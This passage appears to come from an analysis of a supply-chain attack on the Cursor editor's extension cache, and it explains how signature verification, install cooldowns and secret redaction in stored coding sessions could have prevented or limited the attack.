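Cursor closed the report with a section on next steps, in which it apologized and wrote that "we can and must do better".

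### How an editor could detect a swapped file

Suppose an extension is a single file containing the word `hello`. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns that file into a 64-character code starting with `2cf24dba`. If an attacker changes just one letter, making the file `Hello`, the hash starts with `185f8db3` instead. An editor that has the correct hash can compute the hash of the downloaded file and refuse to install it if the two differ.

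The difficulty is getting the right hash to the editor. If Cursor stored it in the cache next to the file, an attacker who could write to the cache would replace both. The editor could fetch the hash directly from Open VSX, but it would then depend on a second service for every installation. A digital signature avoids both problems.

This toy version of RSA, a common signature method, uses only the last character of the hash to keep the numbers small.

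1. **Keys.** The registry picks a public key, made up of the numbers 33 and 3, and a private key, 7. Every editor has a copy of the public key. The private key stays with the registry.
2. **Signing.** The genuine file's hash ends in 4. The registry raises 4 to the power of 7, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature, and it travels with the file.
3. **Checking.** The editor raises 16 to the power of 3, which is 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4. This matches the hash of the downloaded file, so the editor installs it.
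4. **The swap.** The attacker puts the altered file in the cache and leaves the signature alone. The signature still gives 4, but the altered file's hash ends in 9, so the editor rejects it.

The attacker would need the signature 15, which gives a remainder of 9, and calculating it requires the private key. With numbers this small, anyone could find the key by trial and error, but real systems use the whole hash and keys too long for that to work in practice.

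In Cursor, the extension and its signature are separate files. The error logs in *Extensions Fail to Install in Dev Containers*, a bug report from February 2026, show a package ending in `.vsix` and a signature file ending in `.sigzip`. Someone who controlled the cache could overwrite or delete either file, but could not produce a signature that matched a malicious package.

### When the check would fail

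A registry's signature shows only that the file came from the registry. If an attacker hijacked Anthropic's publishing account and uploaded malware to Open VSX, the registry would sign it like any other release, and every editor would accept it. Editors could catch this by checking for Anthropic's own signature, if Anthropic kept its signing key separate from the account. But if Open VSX required such signatures, each of its thousands of publishers would have to look after a private key.

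It also matters who signs the packages and when, because if Cursor's own server had signed them as it sent them out, it would have signed the malicious copies on October 29. The public key has to come with the editor or from somewhere else the attacker can't reach, because an editor that fetched it from the cache would accept whatever key the attacker had put there.

Cursor also offers its own builds of some popular extensions that are not on Open VSX. These cannot carry an Open VSX signature, so Cursor has to sign them itself or exempt them. An exemption would need to be narrow, or an attacker could try to pass off a malicious package as one of Cursor's.

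The most ordinary way for a signature check to fail is for someone to turn it off or click past it. In *Vscode oss can't verify extensions*, a user of an open-source build of VS Code reported that the editor could not verify an extension's signature but offered the option "Install Anyway (Don't Verify Signature)". The extension then installed normally. Most people who see this message have run into a fault rather than an attack, so they learn to click through.

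The February bug report shows how failed signature checks can lead users to ask for a way around them. In Cursor 2.5.20, the version that runs inside development containers (isolated environments for a project) lacked a component for checking signatures, so Python extensions would not install there. When one check failed, Cursor also removed other extensions from the same batch that had installed correctly. Among other fixes, the reporter suggested that Cursor install extensions without verification when verification was unavailable.

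Relaxing the signature check would have been convenient but unsafe, because an attacker who could write to the cache could delete the signature or replace it with a damaged file, and the editor would still install the malware. Cursor's developers said version 2.5.21 included a fix, and users confirmed that installation worked again in a later release. The thread does not show whether the fix supplied the missing component or relaxed the check.

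### Does Cursor check signatures now?

Cursor can verify extension signatures, but probably does not require verification for most users. In the February thread, someone who appears to work for Cursor wrote that signature verification was new and that they had thought it was "still disabled behind a feature flag" (a switch that Cursor controls). By August, Cursor had documented a setting, Require Extension Signature Verification, that let enterprise teams require a valid Open VSX signature before any installation.

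The malicious extension installed and ran on people's computers, so on those computers the editor either didn't check the extension's signature or didn't act on the result.

By contrast, Microsoft's marketplace signs every VS Code extension at publication, and VS Code verifies the signature by default during installation, according to Microsoft (2025). A file swapped in one of Microsoft's caches should therefore fail the check without the user having to do anything.

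Cursor's enterprise setting should have protected any team using it on October 29, since the attacker had no way to sign files as Open VSX. But Cursor has not said whether any team was using it, or whether the malware reached one that was. Even one infected computer on such a team would mean that the signature check has a flaw.

Cursor has not announced that it will enforce signatures for all users. None of the completed measures in its November report is a check inside the editor. Releasebot's *Cursor Release Notes* (2026), an outside copy of the company's announcements, lists no change to how the editor installs extensions in its entries from September 23 to November 6. Cursor may have made such a change without announcing it, or after those dates.

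One of those entries shows that Cursor can block a release automatically. On November 5, a week after the attack, it introduced a way for customers to build and publish small web apps. Cursor checks each app for problems such as exposed credentials and doesn't publish it until the checks pass or an administrator overrides them. These checks don't apply to the extension marketplace.

Of the changes Cursor has not announced, enforcing signatures by default would probably do the most to prevent a repeat. But the February bug stopped people from installing tools they needed for work, and a similar fault in a check that nobody could turn off would affect every user at once. Still, Microsoft already enforces signatures by default in VS Code, and Cursor has built most of what it would need to do the same.

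### Would a waiting period have worked instead?

A 12-hour install cooldown in Cursor might well have kept the malware out, because Cursor removed it after about 11 hours. Developers cannot shorten a cooldown that their team's administrators have set.

The cooldown depends on the version's publication date, though. If the attacker had swapped the file of a version that was already a week old, the editor would have installed it immediately. An attacker who could edit the cache might also have been able to change the date. Cursor has not said what dates the marketplace showed for 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, so the cooldown might not have worked even in this case.

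A cooldown also delays good updates. A developer who had the malicious version and then set a 12-hour wait would have waited 12 hours for Anthropic's clean version. The delay is usually worth it, since most updates aren't urgent.

Few users may have known that the setting existed. In *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)* (2026), jsimecek asked Cursor to copy a similar feature from VS Code. When told that Cursor already had one, jsimecek replied, "I was not aware of that."

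Companies can also turn off automatic extension updates, but in July 2026 administrators could not enforce this through the system they use to manage employees' computers, according to a reply in *extensions.autoUpdate setting not available via MDM*. They had to send out a settings file instead, which a developer could presumably edit.

### Removing secrets from coding sessions

A check in the editor would protect users from a tampered cache, but it would not protect the credentials in stored coding sessions, which gave the attacker a way into Cursor's tools. Cursor can remove credentials when it records a session, or scan the stored sessions for them later.

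Removing secrets before a session is saved is safer when it works. Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a database connection and pastes in the password. The agent needs the password to do the job, but the session record doesn't have to include it. If Cursor replaces it with a marker such as `[PASSWORD]` before saving anything, nobody can steal the password from the storage bucket, a backup or a supplier's copy.

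However, the filter runs only once and can remove only what it is able to detect at that time. It may well miss a sentence like "the password is the office dog's name plus 2025", because nothing in it looks like a secret. A filter that is too aggressive also removes harmless text, such as file hashes, which makes the sessions less useful for training.

Scanning stored sessions gives Cursor more chances to find secrets, because it can use slower, more thorough tools and repeat the search whenever it learns to recognize a new kind of key. It can also test whether a key still works. But a scan finds a secret only after it has been stored for some time. If Cursor has shared the data by then, deleting the secret from its own copy leaves it in the supplier's. The owner also has to cancel the credential.

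The filter and the later scan work best together. If sessions contained 10,000 secrets and the filter caught 99% of them, 100 would remain. A later scan that caught 90% of those would leave 10. In practice the scan would probably catch fewer, because different tools often miss the same secrets.

Cursor's new scanning covers all its code repositories and "other internal data sources". Cursor did not say whether these sources include stored coding sessions, or whether it scans data again before sharing it with a supplier. It also did not list any improvement to the redaction step, even though the attack inside its systems began with unredacted secrets.

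Deleting older sessions may be the better option, since Cursor would then not need to filter or scan them. Cursor would lose some training data, and deletion only works if the supplier deletes its copies too.
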